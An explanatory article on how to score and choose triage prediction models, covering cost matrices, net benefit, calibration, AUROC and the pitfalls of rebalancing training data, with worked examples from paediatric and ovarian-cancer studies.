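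The counts matter as much as the percentages. The "100% over-triage" at level 5 describes only four people, so this test cannot show whether the tool can recognize someone who could safely go home. In the Korean test, the severe under-triage rate at level 1 was 1.59% for both models, or four children each, and the language model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.3%.

The table still doesn't distinguish a level 1 patient placed in level 3 from one placed in level 5, and readers cannot use it to calculate severe under-triage. The full confusion matrix provides both, and it has only 25 counts on a five-level scale, so there is little excuse for leaving it out of an appendix. For a language model, the matrix should also have a column for replies that contained no valid level.

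## Weighting errors by the harm they do

When one model makes fewer small errors and another makes fewer large ones, the confusion matrix isn't enough to determine which is safer. Someone has to judge how harmful each kind of error is. Expected cost makes that judgment explicit. The tester assigns a number to the harm of each kind of error, and the model's score is the average harm per patient.

### From a confusion matrix to an expected cost

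Ferrer starts with a cost matrix, a table of the same shape as the confusion matrix. Each cell holds the cost of giving a patient the assigned level in that column when the reference label is the one in that row. Correct answers normally cost nothing. Only the ratios between costs affect a comparison of models, so it is convenient to set the cost of over-triage by one level to 1. The score is then

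expected cost = sum over all cells of c × P × R

where c is the cost in the cell, P is the share of patients with that reference label, and R is the share of those patients to whom the model gave that assigned level.

The invented model sorted 100 patients into three levels with 80% accuracy. A hospital might assign a penalty of 5 to under-triage by one level, 20 to under-triage by two levels, and 1 per level to over-triage. The model put four of the ten level 1 patients in level 2, which adds 5 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.20 to the expected penalty per patient. Counting patients gives the same result, since 4 × 5 / 100 = 0.20.

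| Error | Patients | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Level 1 to level 3 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Level 2 to level 3 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Level 2 to level 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Level 3 to level 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All errors | 20 | | 79 |

The expected cost of 0.79 per patient is hard to interpret by itself, so Ferrer divides it by the expected cost of the best constant rule, which assigns every patient the same level. Here, the expected cost per patient is 1.20 for assigning everyone level 1, 0.80 for level 2 and 5.00 for level 3. The best constant rule is therefore level 2, and the normalised expected cost is 0.79 / 0.80, or 0.99. A value of 1 means that the model is no better than the best constant rule, so despite its 80% accuracy, this model is barely better than assigning everyone level 2.

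Because the formula keeps P separate from R, a tester can replace the mix of patients in the test set with the mix the department expects. The columns can also include outcomes other than triage levels. A hospital could add one for "ask a second nurse", with a small penalty for the nurse's time, and one for language model replies that contain no valid level.

### The costs hidden in ordinary scores

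Accuracy is a special case of expected cost. If every error costs 1, the expected cost is the share of patients whom the model misplaced, which is 1 minus accuracy. One minus balanced accuracy is also an expected cost, in which an error costs 1 / (number of levels × share of patients at the reference level). In the Korean children's test, the two scores imply these costs:

| Reference label | Cost of any error, accuracy | Cost of any error, balanced accuracy |
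|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 11.8 |
| Level 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Level 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Level 4 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Level 5 | 1 | 3.8 |

Within each row, every error carries the same penalty, regardless of its direction or distance. Quadratic weighted kappa also implies a cost matrix, in which the penalty grows with distance but is the same for under-triage and over-triage by the same number of levels.

Hu and Dong (2014), in *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems*, worked out how heavily twelve scores for yes-or-no classification implicitly weight each type of error. When errors are few, F1 and kappa give a missed rare case and a false alarm the same weight, however rare the cases are, so F1 doesn't give the rare group the extra protection that many testers choose it for.

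Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, also object to how macro-F1 is constructed. A triage model makes one decision per patient, but macro-F1 splits that decision into five detection problems and averages the results. They see no reason to prefer one such average to another, and recommend an expected cost with a cost matrix that reflects the task.

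### The crossover in the Korean test

Lee and colleagues did not calculate expected harm, but their published counts are enough for a simple version. The calculations below give every under-triage a weight of w and every over-triage a weight of 1, regardless of how many triage levels the error spans.

| | Under-triage | Over-triage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2,381 | 2,157 | 2,381w + 2,157 |
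| Language model | 2,198 | 3,942 | 2,198w + 3,942 |
| Level 3 for everyone | 1,669 | 6,484 | 1,669w + 6,484 |
| Level 2 for everyone | 251 | 13,163 | 251w + 13,163 |
| Level 1 for everyone | 0 | 14,581 | 14,581 |

The language model makes 183 fewer under-triage errors than XGBoost but 1,785 more over-triage errors. That is about 9.8 extra over-triage errors for each under-triage error avoided, so the language model has the lower weighted error total only when w exceeds about 9.8. This threshold is imprecise because it depends on a difference of 183 errors among 14,832 children. If the two models' errors were independent, the published confidence intervals would put it anywhere from about 6 to nearly 30.

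By then, however, both models do worse than a constant rule. Assigning level 2 to every child gives a lower weighted total than the language model once w exceeds about 4.7, and a lower one than XGBoost above about 5.2. Above 5.6, assigning level 1 to every child gives the lowest total. The table below shows each total divided by the 14,832 children, with the normalised figure in brackets.

| Cost of under-triage, w | XGBoost | Language model | Best constant rule |
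|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 (0.56) | 0.41 (0.75) | 0.55, level 3 |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.81) | 0.71 (0.92) | 0.77, level 3 |
| 5 | 0.95 (0.98) | 1.01 (1.04) | 0.97, level 2 |
| 10 | 1.75 (1.78) | 1.75 (1.78) | 0.98, level 1 |

With these flat penalties, the language model doesn't have the lowest total penalty at any value of w. Adding an extra penalty for severe under-triage, which the language model is good at avoiding, doesn't change this. With w at 3, the language model overtakes XGBoost when the penalty for a severe error reaches about 30. But assigning level 3 to everyone, which never produces a severe error, has a lower total penalty than the language model once that penalty reaches about 13.

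A normalised cost above 1 is a sign that the rule that turns the model's output into a decision doesn't suit the costs. By default, XGBoost outputs the most probable level, which suits a hospital that considers all errors equal. A hospital that thinks under-triage is ten times worse wants a much more cautious choice from the same probabilities. Ferrer points out that a developer who can see the probabilities can always bring the normalised cost down to 1 or lower by changing the decision rule. So the table shows that nobody should use XGBoost's default labels when w is 10, but it doesn't show that the model has learned too little to be useful at that weight.

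The table doesn't show that a hospital should give every child level 2 either. Flat weights don't reflect how many levels off an error is, so moving a level 5 child to level 1 counts the same as moving the child to level 4. They also don't account for limited beds and staff, since each over-triage error adds 1 to the total, whether it is the first or the 13,163rd. XGBoost's published precision and recall imply that it put about 1,950 children in levels 1 and 2, close to the 1,669 who belonged there. The constant rule would put all 14,832 there, which amounts to no triage, yet the formula would record almost no under-triage.

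### Costs that grow with distance

A tester with the full confusion matrix can weight larger errors more heavily. In the invented example below, Models C and D sort the same 1,000 patients. Each cell gives Model C's count and then Model D's.

| Reference label | Patients | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 12 / 9 | 4 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
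| Level 2 | 150 | 5 / 5 | 100 / 85 | 25 / 57 | 18 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| Level 3 | 480 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 60 | 380 / 360 | 65 / 60 | 5 / 0 |
| Level 4 | 300 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 55 / 100 | 225 / 198 | 15 / 2 |
| Level 5 | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 15 / 35 | 30 / 10 |

Model C is more accurate than Model D, at 74.7% against 66.2%. The two models under-triage almost the same number of patients, 138 and 133 respectively, but Model C places 29 of them two or more levels too low, compared with five for Model D. The table below scores both models with three cost matrices, where d is the number of levels by which the model was wrong.

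| Cost matrix | Model C | Model D | Best constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage 5, over-triage 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Under-triage 5 × d², over-triage d | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Under-triage 5 × d for levels 1 and 2 and d for levels 3 and 4, over-triage d | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

When all errors carry the same penalty, Model C has the lowest total. When the penalty for under-triage grows with the square of the distance between the assigned and correct levels, Model C's 29 large errors account for half of its total, and it does slightly worse than sending everyone to level 2. Model C is narrowly ahead again under the last matrix, where penalties grow more slowly with distance and under-triage is penalised heavily only for high-acuity patients. Model D does worse than Model C there because it sends 57 level 2 patients to level 3, compared with Model C's 25.

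The last matrix is closest to how the Emergency Severity Index works, since levels 1 and 2 depend on danger and levels 3 to 5 on resources. Triage researchers also weight agreement scores this way. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* uses a weighted kappa that penalizes disagreements most at the most urgent levels. The ranking of Models C and D still depends on choices that reasonable clinicians could make differently, and a tester who reports only one matrix hides this.

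Scoring the current nurses is a useful check on any proposed cost matrix. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* gives a full confusion matrix for nurses on 1,505 children, none of them level 1, with a physician's level as the reference label. The nurses under-triaged 411 children and over-triaged 295. (The article's text gives their under-triage rate as 34.5%, but the rate calculated from the matrix is 27.3%.) With flat costs, the nurses do worse than a rule that assigns every child level 3 once w exceeds about 2.2. With the squared-distance matrix above, their normalised cost is 1.27.

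The most likely explanation is that the cost matrix leaves out most of what triage is for, which is keeping the queue short for patients who can't wait. It is also possible that these nurses were worse than no triage at all, or that the physician's levels were a poor reference. If a hospital's own experienced nurses score worse under its matrix than a rule that assigns every patient the same level, the hospital should probably revise the matrix before using it to reject a model.

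### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually weigh errors with a related measure called net benefit. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient as an emergency, and its weights come from the decision threshold.

Suppose a patient has probability t of being a true emergency. Leaving the patient in the queue does harm only if the emergency is real, so the average harm is t × (harm of a miss). Acting does harm only if it isn't, so the average harm is (1 − t) × (harm of a false alarm). The decision threshold is the probability at which a clinician finds the two equally bad, and there

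harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm = (1 − t) / t

At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A clinician who acts at 10% is accepting nine false alarms for each true case, or ten patients treated to find one who needs it. At 5% the ratio is 19, and at 50% it is 1. Net benefit uses the inverse of the ratio to convert false alarms into true cases:

net benefit = true cases caught / n − (t / (1 − t)) × false alarms / n

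where n is the number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's net profit, with the threshold as the exchange rate. The unit is true cases, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

Their example is prostate biopsy in a group of men, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. A yes-or-no blood test finds 40% of these cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.03. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 / 9 = 0, the same as biopsying no one, so using the test is better than either.

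A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of thresholds that a reasonable clinician might use. It includes one line for treating everyone and one for treating no one. The reader looks for the strategy that is highest across the whole range. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before a biopsy. Their prediction model has the highest net benefit at every threshold except those below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is slightly better.

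The Korean data allow a similar comparison, because Lee and colleagues count how often each model confused emergencies (levels 1 to 3) with non-emergencies. XGBoost missed 1,542 emergencies and raised 1,233 false alarms, while the language model missed 1,128 emergencies and raised 2,415 false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarms accepted per true case | XGBoost | Language model | Everyone an emergency |
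|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.376 | 0.324 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.417 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.454 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.450 | 0.469 | 0.514 |

At this boundary, the language model has the highest net benefit for thresholds between about 22% and 26%. XGBoost is better above that range, and treating every child as an emergency is better below it. Within the range, the language model leads the next best option by less than half a true case per 100 children. These figures treat each model's labels as a fixed yes-or-no test, like the blood test in the biopsy example. A proper decision curve for XGBoost would apply each threshold to its predicted probabilities, which would probably improve its results.

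### Normalised cost or net benefit

Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost and Van Calster and colleagues prefer net benefit, but the two measures are closely related. Ferrer shows that net benefit equals the share of true cases minus an expected cost in which a miss has weight 1 and a false alarm has weight t / (1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at any single threshold, choosing a model by net benefit always gives the same result as choosing by a standard form of expected cost.

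The dispute is therefore about how easy the two figures are to interpret. Ferrer objects that net benefit has no fixed value that marks a model as no better than a constant rule. At the recommended threshold of 10%, for example, the ADNEX ovarian cancer model missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.44, but advanced surgery for every woman scores 0.43, so the model seems to add almost nothing. With the same weights, its normalised expected cost is 0.75, meaning that it removes a quarter of the harm expected under the best constant rule.

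Both descriptions are correct. The gain in net benefit is about 1.4 true cases per 100 women, equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100, and a hospital can weigh that against the trouble of using the model. A ratio of 0.75 doesn't show whether the harm removed was large. Van Calster and colleagues also value net benefit because it is calculated at the threshold clinicians will use. In their account, a tester who uses expected cost decides how much each error counts, then finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost on the test data. For ADNEX, with a miss counted as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 6% rather than the 10% doctors are told to use, because the model underestimates the risk of cancer. The expected cost is 0.35 at 6% and about 0.38 at 10%.

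This is a fair criticism of one way of using expected cost, and Ferrer and colleagues make it too. They reject any measure that sets the threshold on the test data, because nobody can do that in practice, and want testers to score the finished system's decisions. If the labels are fixed before the test, the two camps differ only in how they present the result.

For five triage levels, expected cost is easier to use than net benefit because its formula is the same for any number of levels. Net benefit needs a yes-or-no question, so the tester has to split the scale, for example into levels 1 and 2 against the rest, and choose a threshold for that split. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, as essential to report for models that answer yes-or-no questions.

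Adding up the net benefits at the four boundaries of a five-level scale would be a mistake. Net benefit counts each true positive as 1 at every boundary, so the sum would give the same weight to moving a patient from level 5 to level 4 as to moving one from level 3 to level 2. Millard and colleagues warn against combining thresholds unless a miss does the same harm at each of them. *The continuous net benefit* (2024), which extends the measure to models that inform a range of decisions, finds that the area under a decision curve depends on the same assumption. A tester could report net benefit separately at the two boundaries that matter most, between levels 2 and 3 and between levels 3 and 4, and use expected cost for the whole scale.

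### Who sets the weights

Ferrer advises working with experts in the task to decide how heavily each kind of error should count. Vickers and colleagues describe how to question doctors about this, using cancer biopsies as an example. Nearly everyone would offer a biopsy to a man with a 99% risk of dangerous cancer but not to one with a 1% risk. The interviewer then counts up from 2% and down from 98% until the doctor hesitates. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a risk threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

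A triage version of the question could be, "How many level 3 patients would you move ahead of their turn so that one level 2 patient doesn't wait with them?" An answer of nine means a weight of 9 for placing a level 2 patient in level 3. Nobody can answer this sensibly for all 20 kinds of error on a five-level scale. It is probably better to ask about four or five errors that clinicians can picture, such as placing a level 2 patient in level 3, a level 1 patient in level 4 or a level 4 patient in level 2, and fill in the rest by a stated rule.

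The weights are harder to settle for triage than for biopsies. A man considering a biopsy bears both the risk of an unnecessary procedure and the risk of an undetected cancer, so he can decide which he prefers. Over-triage harms other people in the waiting room, so no single patient can make the trade-off. The department has to make it, and patients' representatives arguably belong in the discussion with the nurses and doctors. The model's vendor should not take part, because it has an interest in the answer.

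Experts also disagree about thresholds, even for well-studied decisions. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries about ovarian surgery, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which is equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms per cancer. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) gives such disagreement, among clinicians and among patients, as the reason for plotting a range of thresholds. For triage, a tester could report the normalised cost at, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and state where the preferred model changes. If one model is best throughout, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. The ranking of the two Korean models changes at 9.8, so clinicians choosing between them would have to decide whether the right value is above or below that.

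Many studies set limits on error rates instead of weighting errors. According to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, earlier work considers 5% under-triage and 50% over-triage acceptable. The two rates usually have different denominators, so these limits don't amount to a ten-to-one ratio. Limits also don't let a low rate of one error make up for a high rate of another. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* fixed its limits in advance, at 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, 15% for under-triage of non-urgent cases and 30% for over-triage. The upper end of each confidence interval had to fall below the limit. The system failed both under-triage tests, with rates of 6.9% for urgent cases and 18.4% for non-urgent ones, but its over-triage rate was only 11.0%. A more cautious setting might have passed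 all three. Limits are easy to check and hard to argue away afterwards, so a hospital may want them as well as weights.

Another shortcut is to derive the weights from the data. Naser, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A cost-sensitive multiclass machine learning framework for postoperative neurosurgical triage (Neuro-TACTIC)*, trained a model on 1,072 patients to decide whether they should go to an ordinary ward, an intermediate unit or intensive care after brain tumour surgery. They combined two cost matrices. One represents staffing costs, using the number of patients per nurse, which is ten on the ward, four in the intermediate unit and two in intensive care. The other represents the harm of under-triage and weights errors by how rare each outcome is. A single adjustable number sets the balance between them. At its lowest setting the model sends nearly everyone to the ward, and as the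 number rises, it sends more patients to intensive care.

The staffing matrix is a good idea for emergency departments because it measures over-triage in units a manager can count. The harm matrix is weaker. Intensive care events occurred in 12.4% of patients, and 24.7% had only events that an intermediate unit could handle, so weighting by rarity counts a missed intensive care patient about twice as heavily as a missed intermediate one. Nobody judged that being without a ventilator is twice as bad as being without close monitoring. Naser and colleagues say that these weights are a practical stand-in and do not measure clinical severity.

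Wherever the weights come from, the tester should fix them before seeing any results. Ferrer and colleagues advise choosing the measure before the models and even before the data, and changing it later only for a very good reason. In the invented example, a vendor free to choose among the three matrices could make either model score better.

### Rewards used in training

Lee and colleagues did assign numbers to errors, but for training, not evaluation. The language model wrote four candidate answers for each child, a scoring rule gave each answer a reward, and training made the answers that scored better than the others more likely. The rule penalized under-triage more heavily, but it also had a modest penalty for over-triage to keep the model from rating every child as urgent.

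Training rewards resemble a cost matrix but serve a different purpose. Developers choose rewards for the behaviour they produce, and may set one higher or lower than the real harm warrants because that improves training. An evaluation cost should reflect how bad an error is for patients, even if no model could learn from it, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

A reward that favours caution also doesn't guarantee a cautious model. A model that can't tell whether a child is level 2 or level 4 may earn the best average reward by answering level 3, which is one level off in either case. This may be why the language model rated most level 2 children as less urgent than they were.

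The training reward is also a poor choice for the final score. Over thousands of attempts, training has pushed the model towards answers that score well on that reward, including answers that exploit its flaws, while a rival such as XGBoost was trained on a different objective. A hospital comparing the two should use error weights that its own clinicians chose, and ask the developer for the full confusion matrix so that it can apply them.

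## Setting decision thresholds and handling class imbalance in training

A hospital that has agreed on a cost matrix can use it to choose triage levels as well as to score them. If a model gives a probability for every level, the hospital can combine those probabilities with the matrix to find the level with the lowest expected harm for each patient. Many developers try to make a model more cautious by changing the training data so that rare levels look common. This also changes the probabilities, so applying the cost matrix to them later could lead to the wrong level.

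### From probabilities to a level

The default rule of picking the likeliest level is best only when every error costs the same, as Ferrer shows. With unequal costs, the best choice is the level with the lowest expected cost for that patient:

expected cost of assigning level v = sum over levels u of (probability of level u × cost of assigning v when u is correct)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of being level 2, a 60% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 4. The department assigns a penalty of 1 for each level of over-triage and 9 for each level of under-triage.

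| Assigned level | Cost if level 2 (15%) | Cost if level 3 (60%) | Cost if level 4 (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 8.10 |

Level 3 is the most likely, but level 2 has the lowest expected penalty, so the patient moves up to level 2. If the penalty for under-triage were only 5 per level, the expected penalty would be 1.00 for level 3 and 1.10 for level 2, and the patient would stay in level 3. The decision changes when the under-triage penalty is about 5.7 per level.

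When costs rise evenly with distance, as they do here, there is a shortcut. The best choice is the first level at which the cumulative probability, counted from level 1, exceeds 1 / (1 + w), where w is the cost of under-triage per level. With w at 9, the threshold is 10%. This patient's cumulative probability is 0% at level 1 and 15% at level 2, so the rule picks level 2. With w at 1, the threshold is 50%, which the cumulative probability doesn't pass until level 3.

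A hospital can change this threshold in a minute without retraining the model, unless it uses a language model that returns only a triage level, like the one Lee and colleagues trained. The hospital can ask such a model to state probabilities, but most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested were as confident in their worst errors as in their correct answers.

A threshold is normally the same for every patient. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, object that this treats a 15% risk estimate based on a full record the same as one based on a record with half the vital signs missing. They train their model with a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and correct levels and is larger for under-triage. The model's confidence score depends on how many form fields the nurse filled in, how long and clear the note is, and whether the form and the note indicate the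 same level. Below a set score, the model gives no level and staff triage the patient themselves.

### Whether the probabilities are right

A 10% threshold works as intended only if the model's risk estimates are accurate at that level. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of being high-acuity, about 10% are. If only 4% are, the hospital accepts 24 false alarms for each true case at the threshold, when it meant to accept nine. If the model underestimates risk instead, the hospital misses patients it meant to catch, as happened with the ovarian cancer model ADNEX.

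The quickest check is to add up the predicted probabilities for a level over the whole test set and compare the total with the number of patients in that level. On the Korean test set, a model's level 1 probabilities should add up to about 251, the number of level 1 children. The total can be right while individual predictions are wrong, so the next step is a calibration plot, which groups patients by predicted probability and shows the share of each group who belonged in the level, with confidence intervals. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot to any single number because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. They also warn against relying on a significance test, because a badly calibrated model can pass it in a small sample and a good one can fail it in a large sample. For triage, the most useful plot is probably the one for the combined probability of level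 1 or 2, since the threshold applies to that probability.

Predicted probabilities are hard to check for rare triage levels, and overall scores can hide errors there. In a French comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.142, compared with 0.385 and 0.524 for the others. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The best model appeared overconfident about the most urgent class, but that class had only four patients. A count of four is consistent with a true expected number of anywhere from about one to ten, which is too wide a range to judge calibration. A model can also get a low Brier score for a rare level without being useful. If it gave every Korean child the same 1.7% chance of level 1, it would score 0.017 for that level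 but couldn't identify which children belonged there.

Ferrer proposes a check that measures miscalibration in units of harm and works for any number of triage levels. The tester calculates the expected harm from decisions based on the model's probabilities, then recalibrates the probabilities and calculates it again. Recalibrating means fitting a simple curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, preferably on separate patients. The difference between the two results is the harm that recalibration would remove. If it is large, the hospital may be able to recalibrate its model instead of replacing it.

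### What AUROC measures

Many triage papers report AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of urgent patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged, at every possible threshold. The Korean test set, for example, has 251 level 1 children and 14,581 others, which makes about 3.7 million pairs of one child from each group. AUROC equals the share of those pairs in which the model gave the level 1 child the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

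AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure calibration or performance at any particular threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

A model's AUROC measures how well it ranks patients by risk, but not how many it will miss at a given threshold. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its model predicts which patients will die or need intensive care or similar treatment within 72 hours of triage. On 553 patients, 64 of whom had such an event, the AUROC was 0.828. At a risk threshold of 10.6%, derived from the development data, the model caught 42 of the 64, missed 22 (about a third) and raised 105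 false alarms.

For triage scales with several levels, papers often report macro-AUROC, the average of the AUROCs for distinguishing each level from all the others. The AUROC for level 3 puts level 2 and level 4 patients in the same comparison group, so it can't show whether the model confuses level 3 with a more urgent level or a less urgent one. *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports macro-AUROC for a scale of red, yellow and green, and infers from the model's gains over a baseline that it could reduce under-triage by 2–4%. In the paper's counts, the new model under-triaged 385 red patients and the baseline 380, but the new model sent fewer red patients to green (66 against 74) and fewer yellow patients to green.

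Some researchers pick a threshold from the curve. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, which tested a Swedish injury model on Norwegian patients, used the thresholds that gave 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Such targets are easy to explain to a hospital board, but Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed sensitivity target can imply very different thresholds, and so different judgments about harm, in different populations. They also reject the common practice of maximizing sensitivity plus specificity. It treats the two as equally important and puts the threshold at the prevalence, which for level 1 in the Korean data would be 1.7%.

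### The meta-analysis of October 2026

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage software and remote triage. Only four, all in adult emergency departments, were similar enough to combine. Their pooled AUROC for predicting critical illness was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The four studies still differed a lot, so a model's AUROC in a new hospital could plausibly be between 0.803 and 0.922. Two studies of children, too few to pool, reported AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.99.

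In each of the four adult studies, the model had a higher AUROC than conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. Part of that gap probably arises because a five-level scale can't rank patients within a level, so many pairs of patients are tied, while a model's probabilities rarely tie.

Ashour and El-Banna warn that these figures do not show that the models are better at the thresholds clinicians would use, improve patients' outcomes, or are ready for use. The reviewers pooled AUROC because most studies did not report sensitivity and specificity at comparable thresholds. They judged one of the 14 prediction-model studies they assessed to have a low risk of bias.

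They also projected results for 10,000 emergency visits, using the few studies that reported results at a defined threshold. Models would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients than conventional triage and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is between about one and ten extra false alarms per missed patient avoided, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired, and most departments would accept it. The reviewers calculated these figures by multiplying published error rates by the number of critically ill patients, assuming a share of 5% to 10% where a study gave none. Lowering the threshold also reduces misses and adds false alarms, even without a better model, so the projection can't show whether the models recognize illness better or just flag more patients.

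### Does AUROC mislead when urgent patients are rare?

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) makes the common criticism that, when events are rare, a model can have a high AUROC although very few of its alarms are real. In the Korean data, for example, a model that caught 90% of level 1 children and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would find 226 of the 251 and raise 1,458 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be real. If half of all children were level 1, 90% of the same model's alarms would be real, but its AUROC would be unchanged.

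Critics therefore recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of urgent patients caught, and the area under it (AUPRC). In one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. One model had an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC of 0.13 on that dataset, so it could look good or poor depending on which figure was reported. Ranking people at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.04.

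Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUROC is misleading, because it correctly measures how well a model separates two groups, however rare one of them is. They say AUPRC is lower because it measures something else, which depends on prevalence and, like F1, leaves out true negatives. They think critics of AUROC confuse rarity with harm. A long wait harms a level 1 child just as much in a department that sees one such child a month as in one that sees ten a day. In their view, that harm belongs in a measure such as net benefit. They agree that AUROC is incomplete, and say that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, whether the event is rare or common.

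Defenders of AUROC are right about what it measures, but critics are right that a reader who sees only an AUROC of 0.83 will expect too much. Replacing it with the area under the precision-recall curve doesn't help much. A triage nurse needs to know the number of alarms per real case and the number of missed patients, both at the threshold the department will use.

### Rebalancing the training data

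To handle rare levels, developers often change the training instead of the threshold. Suppose a training set has 10,000 visits, of which 170 are level 1. Under random undersampling, the developer discards 9,660 of the other 9,830 visits at random, leaving 170 level 1 visits and 170 others. Under random oversampling, the developer copies level 1 records at random until there are 9,830, so each original appears about 58 times on average.

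SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new patients instead of copying real ones. For each level 1 patient, the software finds the five most similar level 1 patients, picks one at random and places a new patient at a random point on the line between the two. Suppose the first patient has a heart rate of 180 and an oxygen saturation of 84%, and the second has 160 and 92%. A synthetic patient a quarter of the way along the line has 175 and 86%. Andersen and colleagues warn that such mixtures can be unrealistic. A mixture of a baby and a teenager may have values that no real child could have, and categories such as "seizure" and "burn" have no midpoint, so they need a special version of the method.

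Class weights multiply the training penalty for errors on rare levels, here by about 58 for level 1, without changing the data. Lee and colleagues used them for XGBoost.

SMOTE is popular in triage research. *Improving Triage Level Classification Using Gradient Boosting Algorithms* applies a variant of it to data from adult visits to a Chilean hospital, where two of the five triage levels held nearly 90% of patients. XGBoost reached an accuracy of 73%. A similar method, CatBoost, was slightly less accurate but identified more of the most urgent patients, and both did poorly at the least urgent level. Both models were trained with the SMOTE variant, so comparing them can't show whether it helped. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department using machine learning* reports that SMOTE and a related method, ADASYN, improve performance at the under-represented levels of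 the Canadian scale.

### The objection to rebalancing

Ferrer explains that a classifier's probabilities depend on how common each level was in training, or on the class weights if the developer used them. Making level 1 as common as all other levels combined multiplies the odds of level 1 by about 58. For a child with a real chance of 1%, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 58 to 99, and the model's output is 37%.

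If the developer weights each level in inverse proportion to its share of the Korean data, a model that learns perfectly will report about 44% for level 2, 38% for level 3 and 18% for level 4 for the patient whose true probabilities are 15%, 60% and 25%. Level 2 is now the most likely, which matches the choice made by weighing the harms of each error. But the developer set the relative harms by accident, and the model no longer reports the true probabilities. If the hospital then applies its own 10% threshold, it counts the harm twice. A patient with a 3% chance of level 2 and a 97% chance of level 3 gets a reported chance of about 13% for level 2 and is moved up to that level. The hospital therefore accepts 32 false alarms per true case among such patients, when it had decided to accept nine.

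Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to recognize cancer in women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had it. They trained models on the original data and on three rebalanced versions.

| | Threshold | Cancers caught | Benign tumours correctly cleared |
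|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50% | about 30% | 96% |
| Original data, threshold moved | 19% | 69–75% | 74–78% |
| Undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE | 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% |

The last two rows share one range because the researchers report them together. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, so rebalancing did not make any model better at telling the two groups apart. It made the predicted odds of cancer about four times too high, roughly the factor by which it had changed the ratio of the two groups in the training data. At thresholds of 30% or more, using the rebalanced models was worse than treating nobody. In simulations with events in 1% of patients, the predicted odds were about 90 times too high.

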